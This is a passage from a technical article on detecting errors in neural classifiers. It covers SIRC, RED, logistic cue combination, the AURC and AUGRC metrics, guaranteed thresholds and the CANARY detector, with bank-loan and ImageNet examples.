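C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁)(1 + *e*^(−*b*(S₂ − *a*)))

S₁ is the confidence, and S₁ᵐᵃˣ is its largest possible value, 1. S₂ is a score that tends to be lower for unfamiliar inputs, such as the sum of the absolute values in the feature vector. A higher C means more trust in the prediction. Xia and Bouganis set *a* three standard deviations below the mean of S₂ on ordinary data and set *b* to 1 divided by that standard deviation. Neither setting requires examples of errors or of unfamiliar inputs.

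The formula multiplies 1 − confidence by a penalty that depends on the second score. The table shows how this penalty affects a prediction with a confidence of 0.97. The last column gives the confidence at which an input with an average second score would have the same C.

| Second score | Penalty | C | Equivalent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.05 | −0.031 | 0.97 |
| 2 standard deviations below | 1.37 | −0.041 | 0.96 |
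| 3 standard deviations below | 2.00 | −0.060 | 0.94 |
| 5 standard deviations below | 8.39 | −0.252 | 0.76 |

For most ordinary inputs, the penalty is close to 1, so they are ranked almost as they would be by confidence alone. The second score has a large effect only when it is extremely low. A plain sum, S₁ + *c*S₂, trades one score for the other at the same rate everywhere, so a weight large enough to catch unfamiliar inputs also disturbs the ranking of ordinary ones. With a plain product, S₁S₂, adding a constant to every S₂ can change the ranking. SIRC avoids this because *a* shifts with the mean of S₂.

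SIRC assumes that the second score does not distinguish right from wrong predictions on ordinary inputs. Developers can check this assumption on held-out data. SIRC seems better suited to local support than to neighbourhood agreement, because agreement should help on ordinary inputs, where SIRC gives the second score almost no weight.

SIRC can also miss unfamiliar inputs when the model's confidence is extremely high. With two classes and a large logit gap Δ, the doubt is about *e*^(−Δ), so each extra unit of logit gap cancels roughly one standard deviation in the second score. If the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1, C is zero, its most trustworthy value, whatever the second score is.

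### Learning the combination from past errors

A logistic model learns the weights from labelled cases:

P(error) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−(*b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + …)))

Here *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the cues. If the cues are the logarithms of two percentiles, the ranking has the same form as weighted log pooling, except that a cue's fitted weight could have the wrong sign. Unlike Fisher's method, a logistic model can account for overlap between cues, because it estimates what each cue adds beyond the others.

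Whether a cue raises or lowers the score depends on which errors the detector is meant to find. If it is meant to find all errors, high confidence should lower the score. Cenacchi and colleagues train their logistic detector to find high-confidence errors among all predictions, so high confidence can raise the score simply because only confident predictions can belong to the target class.

The basic logistic model also assumes that a cue has the same effect regardless of the other cues' values. Neighbourhood agreement probably violates this, since it means little when the neighbours are far away. Developers can add the product of support and agreement as an extra term, or use a decision tree. A tree might first separate applicants with poor support and split only the rest by agreement. The error rate in each final group is then the score, but rates from small groups are unreliable. For example,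 six errors among 40 cases is a rate of 15%, with a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

### RED predicts the error in the confidence value

RED (Residual-based Error Detection), by Qiu and Miikkulainen, starts from the confidence and learns a correction. It uses a Gaussian process, a model that predicts a value for a new case from the values of similar cases and also gives a variance to show how uncertain the prediction is. The method has four steps:

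1. Give each labelled case a target of 1 if the classifier was right and 0 if it was wrong.
2. Subtract the confidence from the target to get a residual. At a confidence of 0.92, this is 0.08 for a correct prediction and −0.92 for a wrong one.
3. Fit the Gaussian process to predict the residual from the input's features and the classifier's full set of class probabilities.
4. For a new case, add the predicted residual to the confidence.

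Suppose the bank has ten past cases almost identical to a new applicant, all with a confidence of 0.92, and the classifier was right about six. The average residual is −0.32. Adding all of it to 0.92 would give 0.60, the share that the classifier got right. RED's Gaussian process applies only part of the correction when it has few cases. If it assumes that the random variance in individual residuals is five times the variance of the underlying pattern, it applies 10/(10 + 5), or two-thirds, and the score is 0.71. Unlike neighbourhood agreement, which measures only how common each label is among nearby cases, RED uses those cases to learn where the classifier has been wrong.

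According to Qiu and Miikkulainen, RED's correction is close to zero far from the training data, so it makes no arbitrary changes there. But RED adds the similarity of the features to the similarity of the class probabilities, so an unusual input with familiar probabilities can still receive a correction. Without a correction, the score is just the original confidence, which can be very high far from the data. The variance is more useful in that case, and on 101 of 125 datasets it separated random synthetic inputs from real ones significantly better than confidence did.

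Those datasets came from the UCI repository, a public collection used to compare learning methods. Qiu and Miikkulainen trained a neural network on ten random splits of each dataset and compared RED with seven other scores, including confidence and Trust Score. Their main metric was average precision, the share of real errors among flagged cases, averaged over different thresholds. RED had the best average rank, at 1.39, followed by confidence at 2.93. RED was significantly better than confidence on 87 datasets and significantly worse on none.

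The advantage was less widespread by AUROC, with significant improvements on 61 datasets and no significant difference on 60. Qiu and Miikkulainen counted a difference as significant if it passed either of two statistical tests, so the counts of significant improvements may be somewhat high. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, RED raised average precision by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points over confidence. All the methods in those image tests used only logits as input features, so the gains are not evidence that distances between feature vectors help.

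### Fitting without leakage

Cues computed on training rows make predictions look too reliable because the classifier has learned from those rows. Suppose the bank's network is right about 99% of its 4,000 training loans but only 92% of new ones. The training loans then provide only 40 errors, many of which may be loans with wrong labels. Confidence is also higher on training loans. A confidence of 0.92 might have a percentile of 0.02 among training loans but 0.30 among new correct predictions, so a threshold chosen on training loans would flag far too many new applicants.

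Qiu and Miikkulainen fitted RED to the training and validation data together, and acknowledge that it can't work if the classifier makes no errors on either. They suggest reserving some data on which the classifier makes at least one error, though the detector would learn very little from a single error.

Corbière and colleagues also fitted ConfidNet on the training set. Its target is the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class. This target differs between a correct prediction at 0.55 and one at 0.99, so a detector can learn from correct predictions as well as from errors. The target still reflects the classifier's unusually good fit to its training data.

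Held-out data avoid the problem, but at an error rate of 8%, setting aside 1,000 loans would provide only about 80 errors. Out-of-fold predictions would provide about 320 from the bank's 4,000 loans. The bank divides the loans into five parts, trains a network on four of them and predicts the fifth, then repeats this until every loan has a prediction from a network that was not trained on it. The five networks have less training data than the final one, so their errors may differ slightly from its errors. Their feature vectors may also be arranged differently from one network to another, so the bank should search for neighbours separately within each network's vectors.

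Cenacchi and colleagues use out-of-fold predictions to choose the classifier, then retrain it on the full training set. They fit the learned detector only on validation data and use test labels only to report results. If the bank instead chose the weights and measured the AUROC on the same held-out loans, the measured AUROC would tend to be too high, because the weights would partly fit chance patterns in those loans.

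The number of observed errors limits how many weights a detector can learn, however many correct predictions there are. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have at least ten events (here, errors) per fitted weight. If the bank has 80 held-out errors, that is enough to fit about eight weights for errors in general. If only 15 of those errors have a confidence of 0.90 or more, that is enough to fit just one weight for high-confidence errors.

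The learned detector of Cenacchi and colleagues takes ten signals, including confidence and margin. With two classes, the margin is twice the confidence minus 1, so it adds no information and the data can't determine separate weights for the two. The fitting procedure also gives extra weight to high-confidence errors, which stops the many other predictions from dominating the fit but does not replace observing more errors.

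## How should a detector be tested and its threshold set?

A bank that accepts some predictions without review needs to know how many errors it will let through, which it cannot work out from AUROC alone.

### The risk-coverage curve

Coverage is the share of predictions that a system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, compute it by accepting predictions one at a time, starting with the most trusted, and recording the selective risk after each. The average of these risks is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), and a lower value is better.

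The table shows the curve for the five loans from the first section, where B and E are errors and confidence is the score.

| Accepted loans | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect ranking | Share of all five accepted and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 40% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C | 60% | 0.33 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A, B, C, D | 80% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
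| All five | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The AURC is (0 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.40)/5, or 0.297. A perfect ranking would put both errors last and have an AURC of 0.13. The difference, 0.167, is the excess AURC (e-AURC).

For a large test set with error rate *r*, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about *r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). Geifman and colleagues subtract this amount from a detector's AURC to get the e-AURC, which they use to compare results across problems, but the subtraction only partly removes the effect of accuracy. A random ranking has an average AURC of *r*, so its e-AURC is about −(1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*). This is 0.077 at an error rate of 8% and 0.243 at 29%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. The e-AURC is safer for comparing detectors on a single classifier, because it subtracts the same amount from each.

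An e-AURC of zero may be impossible for any detector to reach. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, even a confidence score equal to the true probability of being correct had an AUROC of only 0.82. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) divides the gap between a real curve and a perfect one into five sources of error, only one of which is poor ranking.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, replace selective risk with generalised risk, the share of all predictions that the system accepts and gets wrong. The last column of the table gives this share. Joining its values with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.16, called the AUGRC. It depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

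AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½(1 − accuracy)²

For the five loans, this is 0.33 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4² = 0.16. Suppose someone draws two predictions at random. The AUGRC is half the probability that both are errors, or that one is an error and the detector trusts it more than the correct one. (Traub and colleagues leave out the half.)

AURC gives much more weight than AUGRC to errors near the top of the ranking. Among 1,000 predictions, an error ranked first adds about 11 times as much to the AURC as an error ranked 500th, but only twice as much to the AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, Traub and colleagues found that AURC favoured one score over another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. The better score had four of its 446 errors near the top of its ranking, and the images behind such errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed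 the top three scores on five of six datasets.

Giving extra weight to high-confidence errors lets a few wrong labels determine the comparison, which is a drawback even for a detector meant to catch such errors. When the classifier is fixed, AUGRC and AUROC always rank detectors in the same order. AUGRC is more useful when changing the detector also changes the classifier.

### One test for errors and unfamiliar inputs

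Researchers developed error detectors and detectors of unfamiliar inputs largely in separate fields, with separate tests. Jaeger and colleagues argue that both should be tested the same way, because both are meant to keep a classifier's failures from going undetected. Tests for detecting unfamiliar inputs don't measure whether the classifier was right. Tests for detecting errors usually include only inputs like the training data, although many failures in use come from distribution shift.

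AUROC also makes it hard to compare methods that alter the classifier, because each method then has its own set of errors. A method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues therefore chose AURC, which measures both accuracy and ranking.

Their benchmark covers six image datasets and two types of classifier, a convolutional network and a transformer. It includes ordinary test images, corrupted images, new sub-classes of known classes, and entirely new classes. When testing on entirely new classes, they remove the images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong, so the test measures only whether a score separates new classes from correct predictions. The table compares confidence with Mahalanobis distance for a transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

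| Test images | AURC of confidence | AURC of Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| Corrupted | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New sub-classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

Distance did better on two of the three sets of new classes and worse on everything else. The full benchmark showed a similar pattern. No method from the literature beat confidence across the whole range of failures, and methods designed for unfamiliar inputs helped mainly when the classes were new and very different. However, the benchmark tested each score as a replacement for confidence, not as an addition to it.

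Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make confidence look worse than it is. In standard 32-bit numbers, very high confidences round to exactly 1, which creates ties. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, this affected 82% of predictions, and switching to 64-bit numbers raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.859 to 0.949. Almost any informative second cue would seem to help the 32-bit version, just by breaking ties.

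Later work has changed the metric but largely kept the main conclusion. When Traub and colleagues re-evaluated the benchmark with AUGRC, no score consistently beat confidence, although averaging over repeated runs with random units switched off improved the confidence score in most settings. Kalita and Singh cite a later benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no single score was best throughout.

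Li and colleagues recommend separate scores for familiarity and trust, and they adapted the test so that the system accepts a prediction only if both scores clear their thresholds. They use the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are correct with the share of familiar inputs that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Their metric, DS-F1, is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds. Adding a second score improved results notably on very unfamiliar images but only marginally on images closer to the training data.

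Some of the advantage is guaranteed, because a pair of thresholds can always match a single one if one of the pair is set to accept everything. DS-F1 also uses the test labels to choose the best pair, so it probably overstates what a bank could achieve with thresholds chosen in advance.

### Capture and precision

When people can review only a fixed share of predictions, two simpler measures are often more useful. Capture is the share of target errors that are reviewed, and precision is the share of reviewed predictions that are target errors.

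Suppose a bank makes 10,000 predictions, of which 100 are high-confidence errors, and has a review budget of 20%, or 2,000 files. If a detector captures 70 of the errors, its capture is 70% and its precision is 70/2,000, or 3.5%. The officers read about 29 files for each high-confidence error they find.

A precision of 3.5% is 3.5 times what random selection would achieve, since that would find 20 errors, a precision of 1%. Even a perfect detector could not exceed 5%, because there are only 100 errors to find. Precision also falls when errors become rarer. If there were only 50 high-confidence errors and capture stayed at 70%, precision would fall to 1.75%. Comparing precision between datasets therefore makes little sense without their error rates. The officers may also find low-confidence errors in the same 2,000 files, so a report should state which errors it counts.

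### Testing what a cue adds to confidence

The AUROC of a cue used alone is a poor guide to how much the cue adds to a combined detector. Shin and Kim found that whether they measured distance within the predicted class mattered more than any other choice when they used distance alone, but much less when they combined distance with confidence on ordinary images.

The most direct test compares cases of equal confidence. Developers sort held-out predictions into narrow confidence bins and measure the cue's AUROC within each bin. Wide bins can mislead because confidence still varies within them. If errors in the bin above 0.90 have an average confidence of 0.94 and correct predictions average 0.98, any cue that tracks confidence will seem to distinguish them. Kalita and Singh's comparison within groups of similar margin is a test of this kind.

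In another test, developers fit one logistic model on confidence and the margin and a second that adds the cue, then compare the two on held-out data. With more than two classes, a stricter version also gives both models the entropy or all the logits, so that the cue is not credited with information already in the classifier's output.

Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, ran such a comparison with a CIFAR-10 network that was right 92.9% of the time. Confidence alone had an AUROC of 0.923, and a logistic model with confidence and entropy had 0.924. Adding the distance to the centre of the predicted class lowered the AUROC to 0.881. Distance alone scored 0.822.

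Distance may still have carried extra information. A better combination could have ignored it and kept an AUROC of 0.924, so the fitting method was at least partly responsible for the drop. The fitting data contained only 76 errors, and logistic regression maximises the likelihood of the labels, not the quality of the ranking. The distance measure was also deliberately simple, and Gogulapati used only one network and one random seed. Still, the result shows that adding a cue can make a detector considerably worse.

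Developers can test a detector that combines several cues by removing one cue at a time, refitting the rest and measuring how much performance drops. This shows what each cue adds to all the others, but it understates the value of cues that overlap. If neighbourhood agreement and distance to the predicted class provide the same evidence, removing either may change almost nothing, while removing both makes the detector noticeably worse, so it helps to test removing related cues together as well.

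The fitted weights cannot replace this test. In Gogulapati's model, higher confidence raised the estimated chance of an error when entropy and distance stayed the same. Confidence and entropy overlap so much that neither weight has a simple meaning by itself.

Developers should test the detector under shifts they did not use for tuning, because the gain from a signal can depend on having tuned on the same shift, as the gain from stability did on noisy images. Before testing, they need to fix all the detector's settings, including the weights (as Shin and Kim do), the number of neighbours and the data used to compute each percentile.

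### A fair baseline for high-confidence errors

If the target is errors with a confidence of 0.90 or more, ranking by low confidence is a very weak baseline, because the officers can run out of reviews before they reach any of them. Suppose 7,000 of the bank's 10,000 predictions have a confidence of 0.90 or more. With 2,000 reviews, this baseline catches none of the 100 target errors, because every review goes to one of the 3,000 less confident predictions. A detector that picked 2,000 files at random from the 7,000 would catch about 29, using no evidence beyond the confidence threshold.

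A fairer baseline also uses the threshold that defines a high-confidence error. The simplest version flags predictions in order of increasing confidence, starting at 0.90. If high-confidence errors are concentrated near the threshold, this baseline might capture 60% of them. A multi-cue detector that captures 70% would then beat ordinary low-confidence flagging, which captures none, by 70 percentage points. It would beat the fairer baseline by only 10 points, and only those 10 could come from the extra cues.

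When the multi-cue detector learns from labelled errors, the confidence-only baseline should learn from the same ones. A logistic model on raw confidence can't produce the useful ranking, which jumps up at 0.90 and then falls, because the model's score can only rise or only fall as confidence increases. Adding an indicator for confidence of at least 0.90 solves this, as does using a small decision tree. The choice of baseline model matters for the four-cue detector of Cenacchi and colleagues because its main target is high-confidence errors.

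### When there are few errors

The precision of a test depends much more on the number of errors in the test set than on the total number of predictions. If a detector captures 70 of 100 errors, an exact 95% interval for its capture rate runs from 60% to 79%. If it captures 9 of 15, the interval runs from 32% to 84%, even if the test set contains thousands of correct predictions.

Comparing two detectors on the same errors is more informative than comparing two such intervals. Suppose one detector catches 9 of the 15 errors and another catches 7. If the first catches four that the second misses, and the second catches two that the first misses, only those six errors distinguish them. If the detectors were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 69% of the time.

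Bootstrapping gives confidence intervals for measures that have no simple interval formula. Developers draw many new test sets from the original, with replacement, and recompute the difference between detectors each time. A bank should resample customers rather than individual loans, because loans to the same customer are not independent.

Traub and colleagues used 500 bootstrap samples to check their rankings and adjusted their significance tests for the number of comparisons. However, they treated each bootstrap sample as a separate observation in those tests. Resampling a test set adds no evidence, so even tiny differences can appear significant. Traub and colleagues also warn against choosing a single best score from average ranks alone.

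Choosing the best of several detectors creates a further bias. Suppose ten detectors each have a true capture of 60%, and the bank tests them on 80 errors. Each measured capture has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the measurements were independent, the highest would average about 68%. The bias is smaller in practice because detectors tested on the same errors tend to do well or badly together. The bank should choose the detector on validation data and measure its performance on a separate test set. Each setting that developers tried, including each value of *k*, counts as another detector.

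### Setting the threshold from costs

If officers can read exactly 50 files a week, the bank can have them review the 50 most suspicious. Otherwise, the threshold should depend on what reviews and errors cost. Suppose a review costs £20, an undetected error costs £1,000, and officers correct every error they see. A review is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 20/1,000, or 2%. If officers correct only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 2.5%.

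This rule needs a calibrated probability of error, so calibration matters for setting a threshold even when it does not improve the ranking. A bank with only a ranking can estimate the error rate among held-out cases with similar scores.

Whether to review more files depends on the error rate among the next files to be reviewed, not the average over all reviews. In the earlier example, 2,000 reviews cost £40,000 and prevent £70,000 of losses. If the first 1,000 find 60 of the 70 errors, the other 1,000 cost £20,000 but prevent only £10,000 of losses, so the bank should do fewer reviews.

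Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, note that meaningful costs are often hard to state, for example when a car must decide whether to hand control back to its driver. They instead let the user set a target error rate for accepted predictions and look for the threshold that accepts the most predictions while meeting that target.

### Guarantees on accepted predictions

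Choosing the threshold at which the held-out error rate is just below the target is not enough, because the observed rate may be low by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv use an upper bound instead. If a threshold accepts *m* held-out predictions and *k* of them are wrong, the bound is the value of *b* that solves

Σ C(*m*, *j*) *b*ʲ (1 − *b*)^(*m* − *j*) = δ, summed over *j* from 0 to *k*

Here C(*m*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *m*. If the true error rate were *b*, the chance of seeing *k* or fewer errors would be exactly δ. With no errors among 100 accepted loans and δ = 0.05, the bound is 3.0%, so 100 loans are too few to guarantee an error rate of 1% or less.

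Trying several thresholds raises the chance that one passes by luck. The algorithm searches by repeatedly halving the range of possible thresholds, which takes about ten steps for 1,000 labelled cases. To account for the repeated tests, it divides δ by the number of steps. With ten steps, the bound for 100 error-free loans rises to 5.2%.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ to 0.001 and used about 5,000 labelled images to choose thresholds for a network with an error rate of about 6.5%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of new test images and was wrong on 0.92% of them. With a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and was wrong on 4.9% of those.

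The guarantee holds even if the detector ranks predictions poorly, but the system may then have to accept very few predictions to meet the target error rate, or may fail to meet it at all. Coverage (the share of predictions accepted) at the same guaranteed error rate is therefore a practical way to compare detectors.

Gogulapati made this comparison with 315 rules, from five scores, 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set. Dividing δ = 0.05 by 315 means that a rule must accept at least 171 calibration images without an error to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 59 if it were the only rule. With 250 calibration images, neither distance nor the three-cue combination met the 5% target. With 1,000 calibration images, entropy accepted 84.8% of test images and the three-cue combination accepted 80.6%.

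Of the images accepted using entropy, 2.05% were wrong. This observed rate is well below the 5% target because the rule was certified using a cautious upper bound on the error rate. The observed rate could be higher in another sample.

Conformal risk control offers a different guarantee: it limits the expected value of a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. It applies to generalised risk (the share of all predictions that are both accepted and wrong) but not to selective risk (the error rate among accepted predictions), which can rise when a stricter threshold rejects correct predictions. With 1,000 calibration loans and a target of 2%, the bank chooses the loosest threshold that accepts at most 19 errors, since (19 + 1)/1,001 is just under 2%. On average over calibration sets, at most 2% of all new predictions will then be both accepted and wrong. If the bank accepts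 80% of predictions, this corresponds to an error rate of up to 2.5% among them.

These guarantees assume that the calibration cases and the new cases resemble independent draws from the same distribution, though conformal risk control needs only that their order carries no information. They also require the bank to fix the classifier and the detector before it looks at the calibration labels. The guarantees apply to the population as a whole, so the error rate among accepted seasonal workers could be far above the target.

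Distribution shift breaks the assumption without changing the computed bound. In the earlier example of a recession, a threshold set beforehand would keep accepting the same kinds of loans, although they would now default more often. The bank would need recent labelled loans to detect the change, but it may take years to learn whether a new loan is repaid.

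## Which local cues still help an image classifier once confidence is known?

Shin and Kim tested which distances between feature vectors add information beyond confidence, and used the results to build a detector called CANARY. Most of their experiments used networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

### Separating the choices behind a distance score

A distance score depends on which directions of the feature vector it keeps, how it measures distance, and which training images it compares against. Existing methods differ in several of these choices at once, so comparing the methods does not show which choice matters. Shin and Kim therefore ran a factorial experiment, in which they tested the options in combination and estimated the effect of each by averaging over the other choices.

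They compressed the feature vectors and scored only the residual, the part that the compression failed to reproduce. For compression, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the features vary most, and autoencoders, neural networks trained to compress and rebuild their input. Their distance measures included nearest-neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance. They compared each image with either the whole training set or only the training images from its predicted class.

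When distance was the only cue, the choice of comparison images affected the AUROC most. On the network ViT-B/16, comparing each image only with images from its predicted class raised the AUROC by 5.6 percentage points, while the choice of compression method changed it by 2.1 points and the choice of distance measure by 1.5. But once Shin and Kim combined distance with confidence, the advantage of using only the predicted class shrank to about 0.2 points on every network.

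### Why comparison with the predicted class adds so little

Shin and Kim's explanation is that the classifier has already used the features that separate the classes. A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose two equally common classes form round Gaussian clouds with a standard deviation of 1 and centres 4 units apart. Let *t* be an image's distance from the predicted class's centre along the line joining the centres, and let *s* be its distance from that line. The squared distances to the two centres are *t*² + *s*² and (4 − *t*)² + *s*². The ideal logit gap is half the difference between them:

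gap = ½[(4 − *t*)² + *s*² − *t*² − *s*²] = 8 − 4*t*

The *s* terms cancel, so an image with *t* = 1 has a confidence of 0.982 whether *s* is 0 or 3, even though its distance from the predicted class's centre rises from 1 to 3.2.

Distance to the predicted class therefore mixes *t*, which determines the confidence, with *s*, which does not affect it. Used alone, distance can help identify errors through *t*, because images near the boundary are misclassified more often. Once confidence is known, only *s* can add information. In this example it adds none, because the confidence is already the exact probability that the prediction is correct. In a real network, *s* helps if images that are unusual for their predicted class are misclassified more often than their confidence implies.

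### How CANARY works

CANARY needs no further training of the network. It works as follows:

1. Take the training images that the network classifies correctly, and use PCA to find the 512 directions along which their feature vectors vary most.
2. Subtract the average feature vector from each image's feature vector and remove those 512 directions. For ViT-B/16, this leaves 256 of the 768 dimensions.
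3. For a new image, measure the distance from its residual to the 100th nearest residual among the correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
4. Convert the distance and the confidence to percentiles and combine them by weighted log pooling, as described earlier, with one tuned weight.

Shin and Kim chose nearest-neighbour distance because no single formula suited every network. On ViT-B/16, fitting a separate Gaussian to each class worked about as well as nearest-neighbour distance when each was the only cue, with AUROCs of 0.748 and 0.747 respectively. On ConvNeXt-B, where extreme feature values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the Gaussian method scored 0.746 and nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.771.

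They kept the comparison with the predicted class because it mattered more under distribution shift. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, distance to the predicted class improved on confidence for every network. Distance to the whole training set helped less, and on ViT-B/16 it made the ranking worse than with confidence alone.

The case for removing the 512 main directions is weaker. On Swin-B, where CANARY raises the AUROC by 0.008, keeping every direction changed its AUROC by less than 0.001, although Shin and Kim write that a detector can avoid redundancy only by removing the main ones. Their explanation is that pooling with confidence already makes the redundant directions harmless. If so, removing them mainly reduces storage and computation, and pooling an ordinary nearest-neighbour distance within the predicted class should work almost as well.

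### Consistent but small gains

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 shifted conditions each, for a total of 385 combinations of network and condition. Seventy-five of the conditions applied one of 15 types of corruption, at one of five severities, to ImageNet photographs. The other two were ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, the second of which contains artistic and other renditions of the classes.

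CANARY was at least as good as confidence in 382 of the 385 conditions by e-AURC, which measures ranking quality after allowing for accuracy. It was at least as good in 379 by AUROC, where its largest loss was 0.0002. The table shows the average AUROC over the 77 conditions for three of the networks. "Deep kNN" in the table is the distance rₖ of Sun and colleagues, measured to the whole training set, not the layer-by-layer method of Papernot and McDaniel.

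| Score | Includes confidence? | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | Yes | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Trust Score | No | 0.8262 | 0.8357 | 0.8073 |
| Deep kNN | No | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| SIRC with feature size | Yes | 0.8362 | 0.8515 | 0.8285 |
| SIRC with residual size | Yes | 0.8471 | 0.8533 | 0.8317 |
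| CANARY | Yes | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

CANARY improves only very slightly on confidence for ViT-B/16. Out of 10,000 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, it rates the error as less reliable in about 8 more pairs than confidence does, compared with about 88 more on EfficientNet-B4. The e-AURC fell from 0.0582 to 0.0578 on ViT-B/16 and from 0.0875 to 0.0780 on EfficientNet-B4. These averages cover predictions at every level of confidence, so they do not show how many high-confidence errors reviewers would see if they could check only a limited number of predictions.

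The 382 successes are also not fully independent, because most of the conditions are altered versions of the same photographs. A high weight on confidence keeps CANARY's ranking close to that of confidence alone, which guards against large losses but also limits the gains. Suppose an image has a confidence percentile of 0.50 and a distance percentile of 0.01. With ViT-B/16's weight of 0.95, it ranks level with an image of perfectly typical distance and a confidence percentile of 0.39. With EfficientNet-B4's weight of 0.70, the equivalent confidence percentile is 0.07.

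Trust Score, Deep kNN and Mahalanobis distance replace confidence, while CANARY adds to it, so the table does not compare the distances on equal terms. The two versions of SIRC, Xia and Bouganis's method, are easier to compare fairly because they use the same combination formula. The version that uses the size of the residual beat the one that uses the size of the whole feature vector on all five networks. But on DINOv2, a network that learned its features without labels, the order reversed, and the version that uses feature size also slightly beat CANARY (0.8550 against 0.8538).

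CANARY's main advantage over its rivals is that its AUROC rarely falls below that of confidence alone. SIRC with residual size narrowly beat CANARY on ResNet-50 (0.8407 against 0.8401), but across the 385 conditions SIRC's AUROC fell below that of confidence 170 times, by as much as 0.039. Trust Score fell below confidence 368 times.

Some conditions contain much more evidence than CANARY uses. On ImageNet-R, fDBD, a score based on distances to class boundaries, beat CANARY for all five networks. On ViT-B/16 it scored 0.8559, against 0.8289 for CANARY and 0.8272 for confidence, so these distances can add information under shift. But fDBD matched or beat the AUROC of confidence in only 40 of the 385 conditions, so it would be a risky replacement without knowing which shift to expect.

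### Gains grow where confidence ranks errors worse

Shin and Kim report that CANARY helps most on networks whose confidence is worst at ranking errors on ordinary images.

| Network | AUROC of confidence on ordinary images | Weight on confidence | AUROC gain under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8783 | 0.95 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8757 | 0.95 | 0.0012 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8714 | 0.80 | 0.0045 |
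| Swin-B | 0.8607 | 0.80 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8482 | 0.70 | 0.0088 |

Some of this is expected, because a weaker baseline leaves more room to improve. But that can't be the whole explanation, because CANARY also closed a larger share of the gap to a perfect AUROC on EfficientNet-B4 (about 5%) than on ViT-B/16 (about 0.5%).

To check whether network design was responsible, Shin and Kim compared two copies of ViT-B/16 with the same pretraining data but different fine-tuning. On ordinary images, confidence had an AUROC of 0.8783 for the first copy and 0.8651 for the second. Under shift, CANARY's average gain was 0.08 percentage points for the first and 0.42 for the second. On ObjectNet, a separately collected set of photographs, the gains were about zero and 1.04 points. The second copy was also slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%), so low accuracy does not explain its larger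 gains.

Shin and Kim conclude that the gain depends on the quality of the confidence ranking. The check rules out differences in architecture, size and pretraining data as explanations. However, fine-tuning may have changed the feature vectors as well as the confidence, and comparing one pair of networks cannot separate those effects.

They acknowledge that they observed the pattern empirically and have not derived it. It also seems too loose to predict the size of a gain. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 had almost the same AUROC on ordinary images as the ImageNet ResNet-50 (0.8752 against 0.8757), but it gained 0.0045 under shift, compared with 0.0012 for the ResNet-50. Developers can still treat a weak confidence ranking on held-out images as a reason to try CANARY.

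CANARY misses errors whose features are typical of the wrong class. Shin and Kim suggest catching these by adding distances to class boundaries or evidence taken directly from the image, but they have not tested either.

### Findings from other image classifiers

Gogulapati's experiment also suggests that distance to the predicted class is a poor addition to confidence. Adding distance made the ranking worse, which redundancy alone would not explain. The ranking worsened mostly among the most trusted predictions. When the system accepted half of the 10,000 test images, it accepted 8 errors using entropy and 34 using the three-cue combination. When it accepted 90%, the counts were almost equal, at 281 and 286.

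Gogulapati offers an untested explanation for the loss. The network's average confidence was 0.981, so most correct predictions had nearly the same confidence, and modest differences in distance could reorder them almost at random in a logistic model. Percentiles spread out the crowded confidence values, which may be one reason CANARY avoided a similar loss.

In a broader benchmark, *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on convolutional networks and transformers. For both types of network, confidence scores based on class probabilities were also the best at detecting errors on ordinary images, while distance and residual scores became competitive only on unfamiliar images. The benchmark tested each score alone, so a score that did poorly might still improve error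 detection when combined with confidence.

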